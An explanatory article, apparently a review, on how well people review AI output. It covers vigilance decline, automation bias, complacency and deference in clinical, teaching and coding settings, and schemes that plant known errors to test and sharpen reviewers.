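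The usual formulas for d′ and the criterion can't separate these causes, because they ignore lapses. The reviewer in the earlier example catches 80% of errors and raises false alarms on 10% of correct outputs, which gives a d′ of 2.12 and a c of 0.22. If this reviewer passes a fifth of the outputs without attending to them, the catch rate falls to 64% and the false alarm rate to 8%. The formulas then give a d′ of 1.76 and a c of 0.52. The reviewer seems to have become less able to tell errors from correct outputs and more reluctant to flag, although their performance on the outputs they read hasn't changed.

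Very low false alarm rates cause a similar illusion. Someone who almost never raises a false alarm can't raise many fewer, so a stricter criterion lowers only the catch rate and looks like a loss of sensitivity. Thomson and colleagues tested this by asking people to watch for the names of four-legged animals in a series of words. For one group, the other words included some animals without four legs, which were easier to mistake for targets. Sensitivity declined over time when the researchers calculated it from all the words. When they used only the targets and the misleading animals, sensitivity held steady, but the criterion still became stricter. Other researchers dispute their argument, and Klein and Feltmate think dismissing every reported loss of sensitivity goes too far.

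### Separating lapses from lost ability

Newer studies vary how obvious each target is and plot how often people report it, which produces an S-shaped curve. A higher criterion shifts the curve sideways, and lower sensitivity flattens it. Lapses lower the top of the curve, because someone who is not paying attention misses even the most obvious targets.

Gyles, Yamani and McCarley, in *Computational Modeling Reveals Minimal Vigilance Changes in a Cognitive Monitoring Task*, use a model of this kind, which in simplified notation is

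P(flag) = (1 − λ) × Φ((x − k)/τ) + λ × g

Here x is the strength of the displayed evidence, k is the criterion, and τ is the random error in the person's judgement of the evidence. λ is the lapse rate, and g is the chance that the person flags an item during a lapse. Φ is the inverse of z and converts a position on the bell curve into a proportion.

In *Deconstructing the Vigilance Decrement*, McCarley, Gyles and colleagues (2026) had 356 people watch pairs of small marks for unusually wide gaps. The pairs appeared 40 times a minute against a flickering background, conditions that should have encouraged a loss of sensitivity, the ability to tell wide gaps from normal ones. Over time, people needed a gap to look wider before they flagged it, their attention lapsed more often, and they became less likely to flag an item during a lapse. The data gave decisive evidence against a loss of sensitivity.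 The researchers also reanalysed an earlier study that had reported such a loss and traced that result to a badly specified model.

*Modeling the Vigilance Decrement in a Two-Boundary Signal Detection Task* attributes falling detection to the same three changes. Skinner, Cook and colleagues (2026), in *Criterion shifts, not declines in sensitivity, characterize the vigilance decrement*, also attribute the decline to shifts in the criterion. The depletion theory is in some doubt, and *A Computational Cognitive Model of the Vigilance Decrement* (2025) criticises even its best form as vague and qualitative. This is fairly good news for review, since a person who can still spot an error may need only a reason to look for it.

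Gyles and colleagues' experiment used numbers, which makes it more like checking a document than most vigilance tasks. They asked people to imagine guarding a computer network. Every 1.5 seconds four three-digit readings appeared, and participants pressed a key if they thought the readings came from malicious activity, which was true of 20% of the sets. The 180 people analysed caught a share of the malicious sets that was only about one percentage point lower in the last four minutes than in the first four. The rate of attention lapses rose from 5% to 7%, but people also became slightly more accurate when they were attending, and their criterion for judging a set malicious did not change.

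The researchers suggest that the criterion held steady because the instructions supplied one, stating that normal readings averaged below 500 and malicious ones above it. A written standard might similarly help a reviewer resist drift, though the experiment did not test what happens without one. The experiment was also short, and its targets were fairly common. In another study with digits, where at most 2% of items were targets, the catch rate dropped by about 35 percentage points from the first six minutes to the next six.

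### From the clock to the page

Attention should decline less when reading AI drafts than when watching a clock, partly because a written error stays in view, unlike a skip of the clock's pointer. Klein and Feltmate report that the psychologist Donald Broadbent, surveying the evidence in 1971, expected no decline in detection for targets that do not vanish. Reviewers also usually set their own pace, so a doctor who notices that their mind has wandered can reread a sentence.

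Reviewers who set their own pace can speed up during the day and miss more errors as a result, even if their attention never lapses and their criterion for flagging an error stays the same. On Lijo's search curve, with errors that take five minutes to find on average, a reviewer who spends ten minutes on each output at the start of the day misses 14% of errors. If they spend five minutes on each by the end of the day, they miss 37%. A vigilance experiment that shows every item for the same length of time can't detect this effect.

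Industrial inspection is a closer comparison than the clock. Klein and Feltmate discuss about 30 signal-detection studies from the 1970s, about half of which took place in industry. Across all the studies, participants' criterion consistently became stricter over time. Significant losses of sensitivity were less common, and were about 20% when they occurred.

*Looks Fine to Me* reports how well people checked AI output early and late in a session. Each of the 36 participants completed six programming tasks with a coding agent, in two rounds of three. In each round, the agent wrote one correct program, one that visibly failed its checks, and one with a silent defect that the checks did not reveal. Participants found and fixed 27.8% of the silent defects in the first round and 51.4% in the second.

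That is the opposite of a vigilance decrement. However, participants saw between the rounds how their first three programs had done, and one said afterwards that a surprise failure had suggested there "might be a trap". The warning and the practice could have hidden a decline from fatigue. Participants did some checking beyond what the task required about equally often in both rounds (92% and 91% of the time). In the second round they aimed more of their checks at the task's actual requirements and were better at recognising a defect.

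*Beyond Lexical Metrics* (2026) looked for habituation, a weakening response to something repeated, among reviewers in AI code review. It found signs of habituation in their behaviour, but not the deterioration in their language that earlier research might have predicted. Their approval rate followed a straight line over time, with no sudden shift that would mark when they stopped paying attention. This trend is weak evidence about the catch rate, because the quality of the code may also have been changing.

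### Checking less by choice

Attention declines partly because people choose to check less. *Looks Fine to Me* reports interviews, conducted before its programming experiment, with 12 regular users of generative AI about times when they had accepted its output without careful checking. They checked less when they were in a hurry, when the task did not matter much, or when it bored them. Some also came to trust the system after it had done well for a while, and stopped checking.

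One participant knew they were not checking and called it "more of a discipline problem" than a lack of awareness. Another said they might not notice when very busy. A third realised only after the AI cited an article that did not exist, which they said "snapped me out of it".

Skimming a low-stakes draft can be a sensible choice rather than a lapse in attention, because close reading may take more effort than catching the errors is worth. But people may misjudge how much checking is enough. In the experiment, participants who had missed a silent defect rated their confidence in the program at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 79% of cases.

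Participants had some idea of how carefully they had checked. Sixteen of them caught one silent defect and missed the other. On average, they rated their checking 0.93 points more thorough, on the same scale, for the defect they caught. Asking reviewers whether they checked an output more or less carefully than usual might therefore reveal more than asking whether they are confident in it.

Time spent was also strongly associated with success. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the silent defects they resolved and 5.8 minutes on those they missed. Some of the difference must be repair time, since participants had to fix the defects they found, so slowing reviewers down would not necessarily help them catch more.

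A visible failure may make people check more carefully, but perhaps not for long. Participants resolved 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a program that had visibly failed, but only 1 of 11 when one correct program came in between. Those 11 cases involved only six people, and the tasks varied greatly in difficulty, though the difference remained after the researchers adjusted for difficulty. Overall, participants caught silent defects about as often after a visible failure as before one. If the brief effect is real, an occasional obvious mistake by an AI system will do little to keep its reviewers alert.

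### Approving by habit

Permission prompts can lead to another kind of inattention. Users of Anthropic's coding agent approve 97% of them, and when the company planted a clearly dangerous command in an experiment, only 13.6% of testers refused it. In interviews, participants described approving commands without examining them and caring only whether the final result worked, and one scrolled through YouTube while the agent ran.

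If someone walks away from a permission prompt, the agent waits, whereas a skip in the clock test goes unreported if the person stops watching. The dangerous lapse with prompts is to keep clicking "approve" without reading them. In the model above, g is zero for someone who does this, so their catch rate can't be higher than the share of prompts they read. Someone who reads one prompt in five, and refuses every dangerous command they read, catches 20% of dangerous commands.

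If everyone who read Anthropic's planted command would have refused it, then only 13.6% of the testers read it. The true share is probably higher, because some testers may have read the command and approved it anyway, not caring what happened in a test environment. Still, unread prompts would explain why so many testers approved a plainly dangerous command.

Repetition is a likely cause of the habit. *Beyond Lexical Metrics* cites the cry-wolf effect, in which people respond less to an alarm after many false ones. Permission prompts are a sort of alarm, and nearly all of them are for harmless commands.

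Review times may show that approval has become a habit, which approval rates can't show. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) treats two patterns as warning signs: reviews that get shorter while the approval rate stays the same, and reviews that don't get longer as the agent's actions become more complex. The second pattern seems the better evidence of habit. Shorter reviews could also mean that people have become quicker at a familiar job, but even a skilled reviewer needs more time to read a long chain of commands than a short one.

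### Breaks, feedback and rotation

Rest restored performance in Mackworth's test, and much shorter pauses have also worked. Klein and Feltmate describe an experiment in which people watched a similar clock while responding to flashes of light. Without interruptions, they missed more targets and reacted more slowly as time went on. A 30-second interruption every five minutes markedly reduced both effects.

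Feedback also reduces the decline. *Periodic performance feedback and cognitive ability interactively mitigate the vigilance decrement* reports an 18-minute experiment in which sensitivity fell by 1.09 standard deviations among people who received no feedback and by 0.40 among those who received it periodically. Feedback kept the catch rate up and reduced the rise in the criterion. The experiment used the standard measure of sensitivity, so some of the apparent loss may have been lapses of attention. In real review, only someone who knows the right answers can give such feedback.

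*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* recommends rotating people between tasks, or between working with and without AI, to prevent fatigue and uncritical acceptance, but does not test this. Working without AI some of the time would also give reviewers practice at the work they are supposed to check.

Mackworth's results support a limit of about half an hour on watching a clock, but they don't establish one for reading clinical notes or code, where the pace is slower and the errors stay in view. An organisation could find its own limit by comparing the share of errors reviewers catch early and late in a session, as long as the outputs are equally difficult.

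Breaks help a reviewer who is tired or whose attention wanders, but do little for one who skims because there is too much to read. If an organisation shortens review sessions without reducing the number of outputs, reviewers have less time for each one. On Lijo's curve, a rested reviewer with five minutes per output would miss more errors than a less rested one with ten, unless rest made them at least twice as fast at finding errors.

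## How reviewers defer to the machine

A rested reviewer with plenty of time can still pass an error, because the AI's answer influences their judgement as they form it. Automation bias can therefore let through obvious errors as well as plausible ones. *A New Argument for No-Fault Compensation in Health Care* describes two forms of this bias: people follow wrong advice, and they fail to act when the system has not prompted them. For example, a doctor who trusts an AI scribe to record everything important may fail to act on a patient's weight loss when the scribe leaves it out.

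### From suggestion to verdict

A doctor writing a note from scratch has to decide when the blood test should be, while a doctor who reads "Blood test in one week" in a draft only asks whether one week is wrong. The suggestion acts as an anchor, a starting point from which people tend to adjust too little.

A machine's suggestion also affects what evidence people look at, since someone who already has an answer has less reason to search for one. *Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in infectious disease medicine, quotes aviation research by Skitka and colleagues, who argued that automated cues make people less likely to seek other information or think hard about what they have. The article also cites a study of computer-read electrocardiograms that wrongly reported an irregular heartbeat. Clinicians accepted the reading in a quarter of cases, and 10% led to unnecessary drugs.

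Each time the AI is right, the reviewer has more reason to trust it next time. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists graded 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Radiologists at every level of experience graded about 80% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right. When it was wrong, the inexperienced ones graded 19.8% correctly and the very experienced ones 45.5%. Because every radiologist saw the ten correct suggestions first, the experiment can't show how much of the deference came from trust the system had earned.

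### Complacency in a flight simulator

Automation researchers call it complacency when people check a machine too little because it seems to be working well. *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) provided the first experimental evidence that complacency makes people miss failures. Across two experiments, 40 people used a simple flight simulator. In the main task, they kept a target centred with a joystick and pumped fuel between tanks while a program watched four gauges for malfunctions. If the program missed a malfunction, the person had ten seconds to notice it and press a key.

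Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992), in *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*, describe an experiment in which 24 people worked with a program that detected malfunctions. Each ten-minute block had 16 malfunctions. For half of the participants, the program's reliability stayed constant. It caught 14 of the 16 malfunctions in every block for some of them (87.5%) and 9 for the others (56.25%). For the other half, its reliability alternated between these two levels from block to block. The researchers told everyone that the program was not completely reliable and that they had to catch whatever it missed.

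Both groups had been good at spotting malfunctions when they watched the gauges without the program. With the program running, people whose program varied were soon catching more than 80% of the malfunctions it missed, while those whose program was constant caught far fewer. The difference was substantial after about 20 minutes. When the researchers switched the program off for the last 20 minutes of the experiment, the group with the constant program improved but still did worse than the other group.

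The rarity of failures does not seem to explain this result. Among people with a constant program, those who had to catch two malfunctions per block did not differ significantly from those who had to catch seven, although the groups were too small to rule out a modest difference. Parasuraman and colleagues suggest that people form a fixed idea of a machine when they first use it, and that consistent behaviour gives them no reason to revise that idea.

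People caught failures very efficiently when watching the gauges was their only task, however reliable the program was. Complacency therefore seems to arise when other work competes for attention. A busy doctor with a consistently good AI scribe is in much the same position as the people who did worst, although a draft note stays on the screen for longer than ten seconds.

### The same mark from a colleague or an algorithm

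People could also become complacent about a human assistant, or anchor on a colleague's suggestion. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) tested whether people defer more to a machine's suggestion than to a colleague's. They showed 1,339 Greek teachers a student's exercise marked 5 out of 10 and asked what mark it deserved. They randomly assigned each teacher to be told that the 5 came from a colleague or from an algorithm.

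Both versions of the exercise came with a wrong mark of 5. A list beside the exercise stated which of its five answers were correct, so teachers could easily work out the fair mark. This was 8 in the version with four correct answers and 2 in the version with one. The table shows the average gap between the teachers' marks and the fair mark. A teacher who left the 5 unchanged had a gap of 3.

| Suggested mark | Fair mark | Gap, colleague's mark | Gap, AI's mark | Adjusted difference (95% confidence interval) |
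|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5, too harsh | 8 | 1.39 | 1.59 | 0.30 (0.10 to 0.50) |
| 5, too lenient | 2 | 1.93 | 1.81 | −0.11 (−0.63 to 0.41) |

When the mark was too harsh, the AI label made the gap 22% larger after adjusting for differences between the teachers, or 14% larger (0.20 points) without the adjustment. Only the label varied, so a more persuasive or plausible answer cannot explain the result. When the mark was too lenient, the label made no significant difference, though the confidence interval includes an effect as large as the one for harsh marks. In an analysis of both versions together, however, the label's effect did depend on the direction of the error.

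The suggested mark probably did more harm than the AI label. Even when the harsh mark came from a colleague, the average gap was nearly half what it would have been if nobody had changed the 5. To confirm that the 5 was responsible, the experiment would have needed a group of teachers who saw no suggested mark.

Goulas and colleagues attribute most of the label's effect on harsh marks to how able teachers thought the grader was. The evidence for this explanation is weak, because teachers rated the grader only after giving their own mark. The explanation is also hard to reconcile with teachers rating the colleague as more able than the algorithm, on average, in both versions. Teachers were also reluctant on average to let AI grade, with a mean willingness of −1.03 on a scale from −5 to +5. People may defer to a machine in a particular case even if they would rather not use it.

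### Physicians and wrong advice

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in Pakistan that tested whether physicians defer to a language model. The 44 physicians had completed 20 hours of training, including in how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations alongside their usual resources. For half of the physicians, the researchers had deliberately put errors into the recommendations for three of the cases.

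Physicians given error-free advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3% for those given flawed advice, an adjusted difference of 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The leading diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with error-free advice and 76.1% with flawed advice, an adjusted difference of 18.3 points.

These averages understate the harm because they include the three cases in which both groups received sound advice. If the groups did equally well on those three, the physicians given flawed advice got the leading diagnosis right in about 62% of the cases where the advice was flawed. NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% of the physicians in each group consulted ChatGPT, so some of those who avoided the errors may never have seen them.

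The trial shows that the errors did harm despite the training. It can't show whether the training helped, because there was no untrained group for comparison. It also can't show whether flawed advice was worse than none, because no group worked unaided.

A physician may not be able to tell that one piece of advice is wrong, but repeated outcomes should eventually expose a bad system. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) reports two online experiments in which 105 and 118 self-described physicians could learn from such outcomes. Each participant saw 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. An AI had supposedly classified half as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as having low sensitivity. For each patient, participants decided whether to give the drug and then learned whether the patient had recovered.

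Recovery rates did not depend on how patients were classified. In the first experiment, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it. In the second, 70% recovered either way, so the drug had no effect. After seeing all 60 patients, participants rated the drug's effectiveness from 0 to 100 for each kind of patient. The correct rating was the difference between the recovery rates with and without the drug.

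| | Labelled highly sensitive | Labelled low sensitivity | Effect size (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working drug: share of patients treated | 89% | 56% | 0.91 |
| Working drug: rated effectiveness (correct answer 50) | 69.5 | 51.0 | 0.70 |
| Useless drug: share of patients treated | 78% | 37% | 0.95 |
| Useless drug: rated effectiveness (correct answer 0) | 67.6 | 47.2 | 0.69 |

By following the AI's labels, participants produced evidence that seemed to confirm those labels, which helps explain why experience did not correct their mistake. On average, they gave the useless drug to about 23 of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients and 11 of the other 30. At a 70% recovery rate, about 16 of the treated patients in the first group would recover and about 8 in the second. Anyone who remembered successful treatments would recall twice as many among the "highly sensitive", even though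 the recovery rates were the same. Only a comparison with untreated patients could reveal that the drug did nothing, and participants had left just six or seven "highly sensitive" patients untreated.

The correlations fit this account. Participants who treated more of the "low sensitivity" patients also rated the drug as more effective for those patients. In the first experiment, where the researchers asked about attitudes to AI, neither those attitudes nor the AI's perceived reliability significantly affected how often participants gave the drug.

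Vinas and colleagues concede that following the classification may have been sensible at first, since the participants knew nothing else about the disease and doctors learn to rely on established classifications. That reasoning justifies the effectiveness ratings less well, because participants gave them after seeing 60 outcomes. The experiments also don't show that physicians defer to AI in particular, because the researchers had found the same pattern among the general public in an earlier study that did not explicitly describe the labels as an AI's work.

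### When experts give the AI too little weight

Experts can also make worse decisions because they underuse a good system. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, had 227 radiologists read chest X-rays with and without an AI's estimate of the probability of a given problem. Judged against the combined opinion of five specialists, the AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, so most of them would have done better by copying it. When the radiologists saw the AI's estimates, their own moved 18% closer to the AI's but did not become more accurate on average.

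The researchers estimated how much weight the radiologists gave to each source. In simplified notation, their model is

log(final odds) = a × log(AI evidence) + b × log(own odds)

"Own odds" are the radiologist's odds that the problem is present before seeing the AI's estimate. "AI evidence" is how many times more often the AI gives such an estimate when the problem is present than when it is absent. If the two sources were independent, the weights a and b should both be 1. In the best-fitting model, a was 0.26 and b was 0.88.

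Suppose a radiologist thinks there is a 20% chance of a problem (odds of 1 to 4), and the AI gives an estimate that is nine times as common when the problem is present as when it is absent. If the radiologist gave full weight to both her own judgment and the AI's estimate, the odds would become 9 to 4, a probability of 69%. With the estimated weights, she ends up at 34%.

If radiologists had only underweighted the AI's estimates, the AI should still have helped a little. But they also treated those estimates as independent of their own reading, although both came from the same X-ray. A faint shadow could therefore raise a radiologist's suspicion twice, first directly and then through the AI's estimate. When the AI put the probability of an abnormality between 20% and 60%, radiologists raised their own estimates on average, although combining the evidence correctly would have lowered them.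 The AI made radiologists less accurate in these uncertain cases and more accurate when its estimate was very low, and the two effects roughly cancelled out.

The same radiologists therefore gave the AI too little weight overall and were still misled by it in some cases. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that, unless radiologists learn to combine the evidence better, either the radiologist or the AI should decide most cases alone. The findings may not carry over to written advice, because this AI gave only a number, with no argument that could persuade the radiologists.

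Dermatologists in a 2025 study by Küper and colleagues also relied little on AI advice, though more on correct than on incorrect advice. *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* contrasts them with the participants in its own pilot study, mostly nurses, who accepted half of the incorrect recommendations. The dermatologists were classifying images in their own specialty, while the pilot participants were judging short descriptions of primary care cases.

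### Tutors who override good advice

*AI Knows Best?* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared 47 trained tutors with 48 people recruited online. Participants judged whether a tutor's message praised a student effectively, for instance by praising effort instead of talent. They judged 20 messages without help and 80 with a label from GPT-4, sometimes with an explanation. The labels were right 80% of the time.

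Participants had only two answers to choose from, so anyone who gave the right answer when the AI was wrong had overridden it. We can therefore treat the results as a catch rate and a false alarm rate. The table averages the four versions with AI labels. The "judging alone" rows show how often people disagreed with the AI's answer without having seen it.

| | Tutors | Other participants |
|---|---|---|
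| AI wrong, judging alone: disagreed | 48% | 46% |
| AI wrong, label shown: disagreed (catch rate) | 30% | 20% |
| AI right, judging alone: disagreed | 25% | 22% |
| AI right, label shown: disagreed (false alarm rate) | 18% | 11% |

The tutors overrode more of the AI's errors, but also more of its correct answers. Both groups had a d′ of about 0.4, so the tutors were no better at telling errors from correct answers. Their criterion was lower (about 0.7, compared with 1.0), which means they needed less suspicion to override the AI.

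The figures would be roughly the same if the tutors had simply accepted about a third of the labels, the other participants had accepted slightly more than half, and everyone had judged the remaining messages as if working alone. The tutors' training seems to have affected how often they deferred to the AI but not how well they chose when to defer. This may be because they were no better at the task. Without AI, they were 69.6% accurate, compared with 71.4% for the other participants. They were also young, with an average age of 22.

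People often misjudged the messages that the AI got wrong even when they had not seen its answer, so deference cannot explain all of the errors they shared with it. Showing the AI's label also reduced sensitivity (d′) in both groups, from about 0.65 to 0.4. Some interfaces avoid this problem by making people answer before they see the AI's advice, a form of cognitive forcing.

The AI's written reasoning made people more likely to follow it whether it was right or wrong, but had no significant effect on overall accuracy. Highlighting parts of the message had no significant effect on either.

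Whether the tutors' scepticism was a mistake depends on how accurate the AI is. In this study the AI was right 80% of the time, the tutors 71.6% and the other participants 75.5%. If each group kept overriding right labels and wrong labels at the rates seen here, the tutors would outscore the others with an AI that was right less than about 58% of the time.

### What decides between too much reliance and too little

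Reviewers should rely on the AI when it is more likely to be right than they are, so they need a fair idea of both its accuracy and their own. Agarwal and colleagues cite research finding that the radiologists with a more accurate idea of their own ability gained more from the AI. The AI also helped most when radiologists were unsure, and did harm when they were already confident, and often correct, that a problem was absent.

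People's expectations of the machine matter too. *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* notes that people often underestimate how reliable an imperfect system is, perhaps because they expect it to be flawless and overreact when it isn't. If so, whether reviewers trust an AI too little or too much could depend on how visible its errors are. They may trust it less than it deserves if it sometimes produces garbled text, but keep trusting it if its errors are all plausible, however often it is wrong.

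Reviewers may accept advice even when they doubt it. In the study of mostly nurses, participants reported less trust in the incorrect recommendations on average, yet accepted half of them. *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* suggests that people may accept a recommendation because it seems plausible, saves effort or is hard to verify. *A New Argument for No-Fault Compensation in Health Care* reports that heavy workloads, complex tasks and time pressure also encourage deference, as we would expect from the flight simulator experiments.

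### What expertise and training protect against

Expertise helps most when it gives the reviewer a better answer than the AI's. The very experienced radiologists in the mammogram experiment could grade an image themselves, and they resisted wrong suggestions more than twice as often as the inexperienced ones. Even so, wrong suggestions cut their accuracy from 82.3% to 45.5%. The disease in the drug experiments was invented, so the physicians had no relevant medical knowledge, and they made the same mistakes as the general public. They needed skill in weighing evidence, which a medical qualification does not guarantee.

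AI assistance helped 48% of the radiologists, but neither experience nor unaided accuracy reliably predicted which ones.

Familiarity with technology does not seem to protect people either. In the Greek experiment, the AI label had a significant effect on harsh marks among teachers who were under 51, had postgraduate degrees or considered themselves good with technology, but not in the comparison groups. Monash University's *Study finds people more likely to trust AI than humans* presents these teachers as the least likely to challenge a harsh AI grade. This overstates the evidence, because a significant effect in one group but not another does not prove that the groups differ, and some of the confidence intervals overlapped. Goulas and colleagues urge caution about these comparisons.

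The trial in Pakistan shows that 20 hours of general AI training is not enough to protect physicians from wrong advice. More specific instruction might do better. Megalokonomou, who is developing a training programme for teachers, argues that people need to see exactly how and when their judgement is likely to go wrong.

Even a simple warning can help when reviewers are able to check the AI's answers themselves. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition*, 175 students classified images of tissue with an AI's help, and warning them that it might be wrong made them less likely to adopt its bias. The task came from *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, where a simulated AI was right about 50 of 60 samples but always wrong about one mix of dark and light cells. The students could see the cells, so anyone who doubted the AI could check its answer.

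## Planting errors and making them less rare

A warning about rare targets did little to help drivers in the road-hazard experiment. How often people encounter what they are looking for seems to matter more. An organisation can raise that rate by planting known errors among the outputs, or by sorting the outputs so that most of the errors are in one group.

### Threat image projection

Many airports use threat image projection software, which adds a stored X-ray picture of a gun, knife or bomb to the image of a passenger's bag. Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025) report in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* that the software usually does this for 1–4% of bags. A screener who suspects a weapon presses a button and learns at once whether the software added it. If it did, the screener inspects the bag's image again without the added picture. Otherwise, staff search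 the bag by hand or test it for explosives.

The scheme makes threats less rare and gives screeners feedback that their ordinary work hardly ever provides. It also scores each screener, and EU rules require those who score too low to take extra training.

There is little public evidence on whether the scheme helps screeners find real weapons. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, cite research in which detection rates rose at airports that adopted the scheme, compared with those that did not. They add that the performance data are classified.

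Screeners' scores on projected items predict how well they detect real ones. Buser and colleagues analysed 1.2 million projected items at one European airport, along with 1,184 covert tests in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through security in their bags. Screeners whose scores were one standard deviation higher had about 1.5 times the odds of passing a covert test. But screeners caught 79% of the real items, a smaller share than of the projected ones, so a score of 90% does not mean a screener would catch 90% of real threats.

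Some projected items are easy to spot because they look wrong. For *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (2022), Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger had 51 screeners rate 600 of these images. In 34% of them, the item was in an impossible position or somewhere no attacker would hide it, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. A screener could score well by learning to recognise the software's mistakes.

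### Better searching or more false alarms

Becker and colleagues tested planting in the laboratory, with students searching for a letter among similar ones. Each kind of target appeared in 10% of the ordinary displays. They added 50 displays that always contained a target and usually gave feedback on those. In the experiment that tracked eye movements, students found 75.6% of the targets in the ordinary displays when there were also planted targets, compared with 68.0% when there were none. False alarms were rare and did not increase.

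However, the benefit was narrow. When students were looking for either a T or an O and the experimenters planted only one of them, students got no better at finding the other. Eye tracking showed that students looked first at letters resembling the target that the experimenters planted more often but did not inspect more letters overall, which may explain the result. A hospital that planted only wrong dates might teach doctors to check dates without helping them catch wrong doses.

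Planting has a bigger drawback when targets are hard to tell from their surroundings. In *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, Chen and Howe (2016) had students search noisy images for fuzzy discs that stood for tumours. In one arrangement, two people read each image and a third settled disagreements. In the other, one person read each image and used the time saved to read extra images that always contained a target, which raised the share of images with targets from 4% to 44%. Readers found more targets with the planted images, but false alarms almost tripled, to about 20%, and sensitivity (d′) was no better. The study compared planting with double reading, so it does not show how planting would affect a reader working alone.

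Chen and Howe also describe an experiment by Wolfe and colleagues in which people searched 1,000 simulated bags, 2% of them containing a target. Ten bursts of 40 extra bags, half with targets and all with feedback, kept the miss rate for the ordinary bags from rising. The bursts also increased false alarms and left d′ about the same. Two later studies, with airport screeners and with specialists checking for cervical cancer, did find gains in d′.

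Plausible errors are more like the fuzzy discs than the letters, so planting errors would probably work mainly by making reviewers more willing to flag outputs. At a base rate of 1%, a reviewer with a d′ of 2 who treats misses and false alarms as equally bad catches only one of the 10 errors in 1,000 outputs and raises almost no false alarms. If planting leads the reviewer to adopt the criterion suited to a 10% base rate, the reviewer catches between four and five of the errors and raises about 18 false alarms. Each extra catch therefore brings nearly five more false alarms, which is worthwhile if the errors are dangerous and a false alarm takes a minute to resolve.

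### A planting scheme for AI output

A hospital running such a scheme on an AI scribe's notes would start with drafts that someone had checked against the recording. It would change one fact in some of them, for example turning "Return in three months" into "Return in three weeks", and record each change. *Known Good, Known Bad* (Lavinda, 2026) recommends such matched pairs for testing AI systems. If the tone or length changed along with the fact, nobody could tell which difference the evaluator had responded to.

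Reviewers would see these drafts mixed in with ordinary ones, without knowing which were planted. Whether a reviewer signed or corrected a planted draft, the software would then have to reveal the change, record the result and restore the original text. Otherwise, a missed error could end up in a patient's record. Similarly, a planted command for a coding agent must never run, even if the user approves it.

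Doctors can check drafts of their own consultations partly from memory, but not drafts from someone else's clinic. Planting errors in a doctor's own new drafts keeps that advantage, but nobody has verified those drafts, so if the doctor flags something other than the planted error, it could be a false alarm or a real mistake. After the planted error is removed, the doctor would also need to reread the draft in case the machine had made an error of its own, as baggage screeners do with bags.

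Planting also adds work. To raise the share of flawed drafts from 1% to 10%, the hospital would have to add 100 planted drafts to every 1,000 real ones. Raising it to 50% would take 980, nearly doubling the reading.

### Planted errors as a test of reviewers

Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, propose planted errors as a way to find out whether people could still check the work if an automated checker failed. The same people would review cases with the checker and without it. If the person's evidence and the checker's are independent, the squares of their sensitivities add up:

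d′² (together) = d′² (person alone) + d′² (checker alone)

In one invented example, reviewers with a 5% false alarm rate catch 50% of errors alone and 91.1% with the checker. Their d′² rises from 2.71 to 8.96, so the checker adds 6.25. If the checker had a d′² above 6.25 by itself on the same cases, some of its evidence would be wasted. That evidence might duplicate what reviewers already know, or reviewers might be using it badly, for instance by deferring to the checker. Testing the checker regularly on new cases would also reveal whether it had become worse.

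Such tests need many cases. Gan and Gan calculate that 100 flawed and 100 correct cases give d′ with a standard error of about 0.25. For the unaided reviewers in the example, a 95% confidence interval would run from a catch rate of about 31% to about 69%, at the same false alarm rate. If 3% of a doctor's drafts contained a planted error, the doctor would have to review more than 3,300 drafts to see 100 planted errors. Most organisations would therefore learn more about their reviewers as a group than about any one reviewer.

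The score also depends on which mistakes the organisation plants. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI system's ratings of teaching videos, including some ratings the researchers had deliberately made wrong. The experts caught 44% of the planted errors, with a false alarm rate of 10%, which gives a d′ of about 1.1. They caught 29% of the ratings that were wrong by two points and 55% of those wrong by four. They did not always change their own rating when they disagreed with the AI's. They revised 21% of their ratings where the AI was wrong and 17% where it was right. A test should therefore record whether reviewers correct an error as well as whether they notice it.

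Gan and Gan point out that planted errors measure skill only on the kinds planted, and Becker and colleagues' results suggest that they also give practice only on those kinds. An organisation could model new planted errors on natural ones that it discovered after review, though this would still leave out the kinds nobody had discovered. The organisation should also retire easy planted errors, since Buser and colleagues found that scores distinguished less well between screeners as the average approached 90%.

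### Balanced feedback and pooled judgements

Labelling platforms already mix items with known answers into people's work. Epping and colleagues used one such platform, DiagnosUs, to test whether these items can reduce misses. In contests with small cash prizes, 290 people looked for cancerous blasts in images of blood cells, the same task the students did in the first study. People got feedback on a third of the images, and either 20% or 50% of those showed blasts. The rest came without feedback, and 20% of them showed blasts. Some people answered yes or no, while others gave a probability.

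With the 50% feedback items, people missed fewer blasts and raised more false alarms, so the two kinds of mistake were more evenly balanced. This held for both answer formats, for individuals, and for the pooled answers of groups of nine.

The researchers also corrected the probabilities afterwards, using the items with known answers:

log(corrected odds) = α × log(reported odds) + β

Here α stretches or shrinks the reported confidence and β shifts it up or down. The researchers fitted both numbers to each person's answers, then to the pooled answers. The table gives approximate results for people whose feedback items were 20% blasts.

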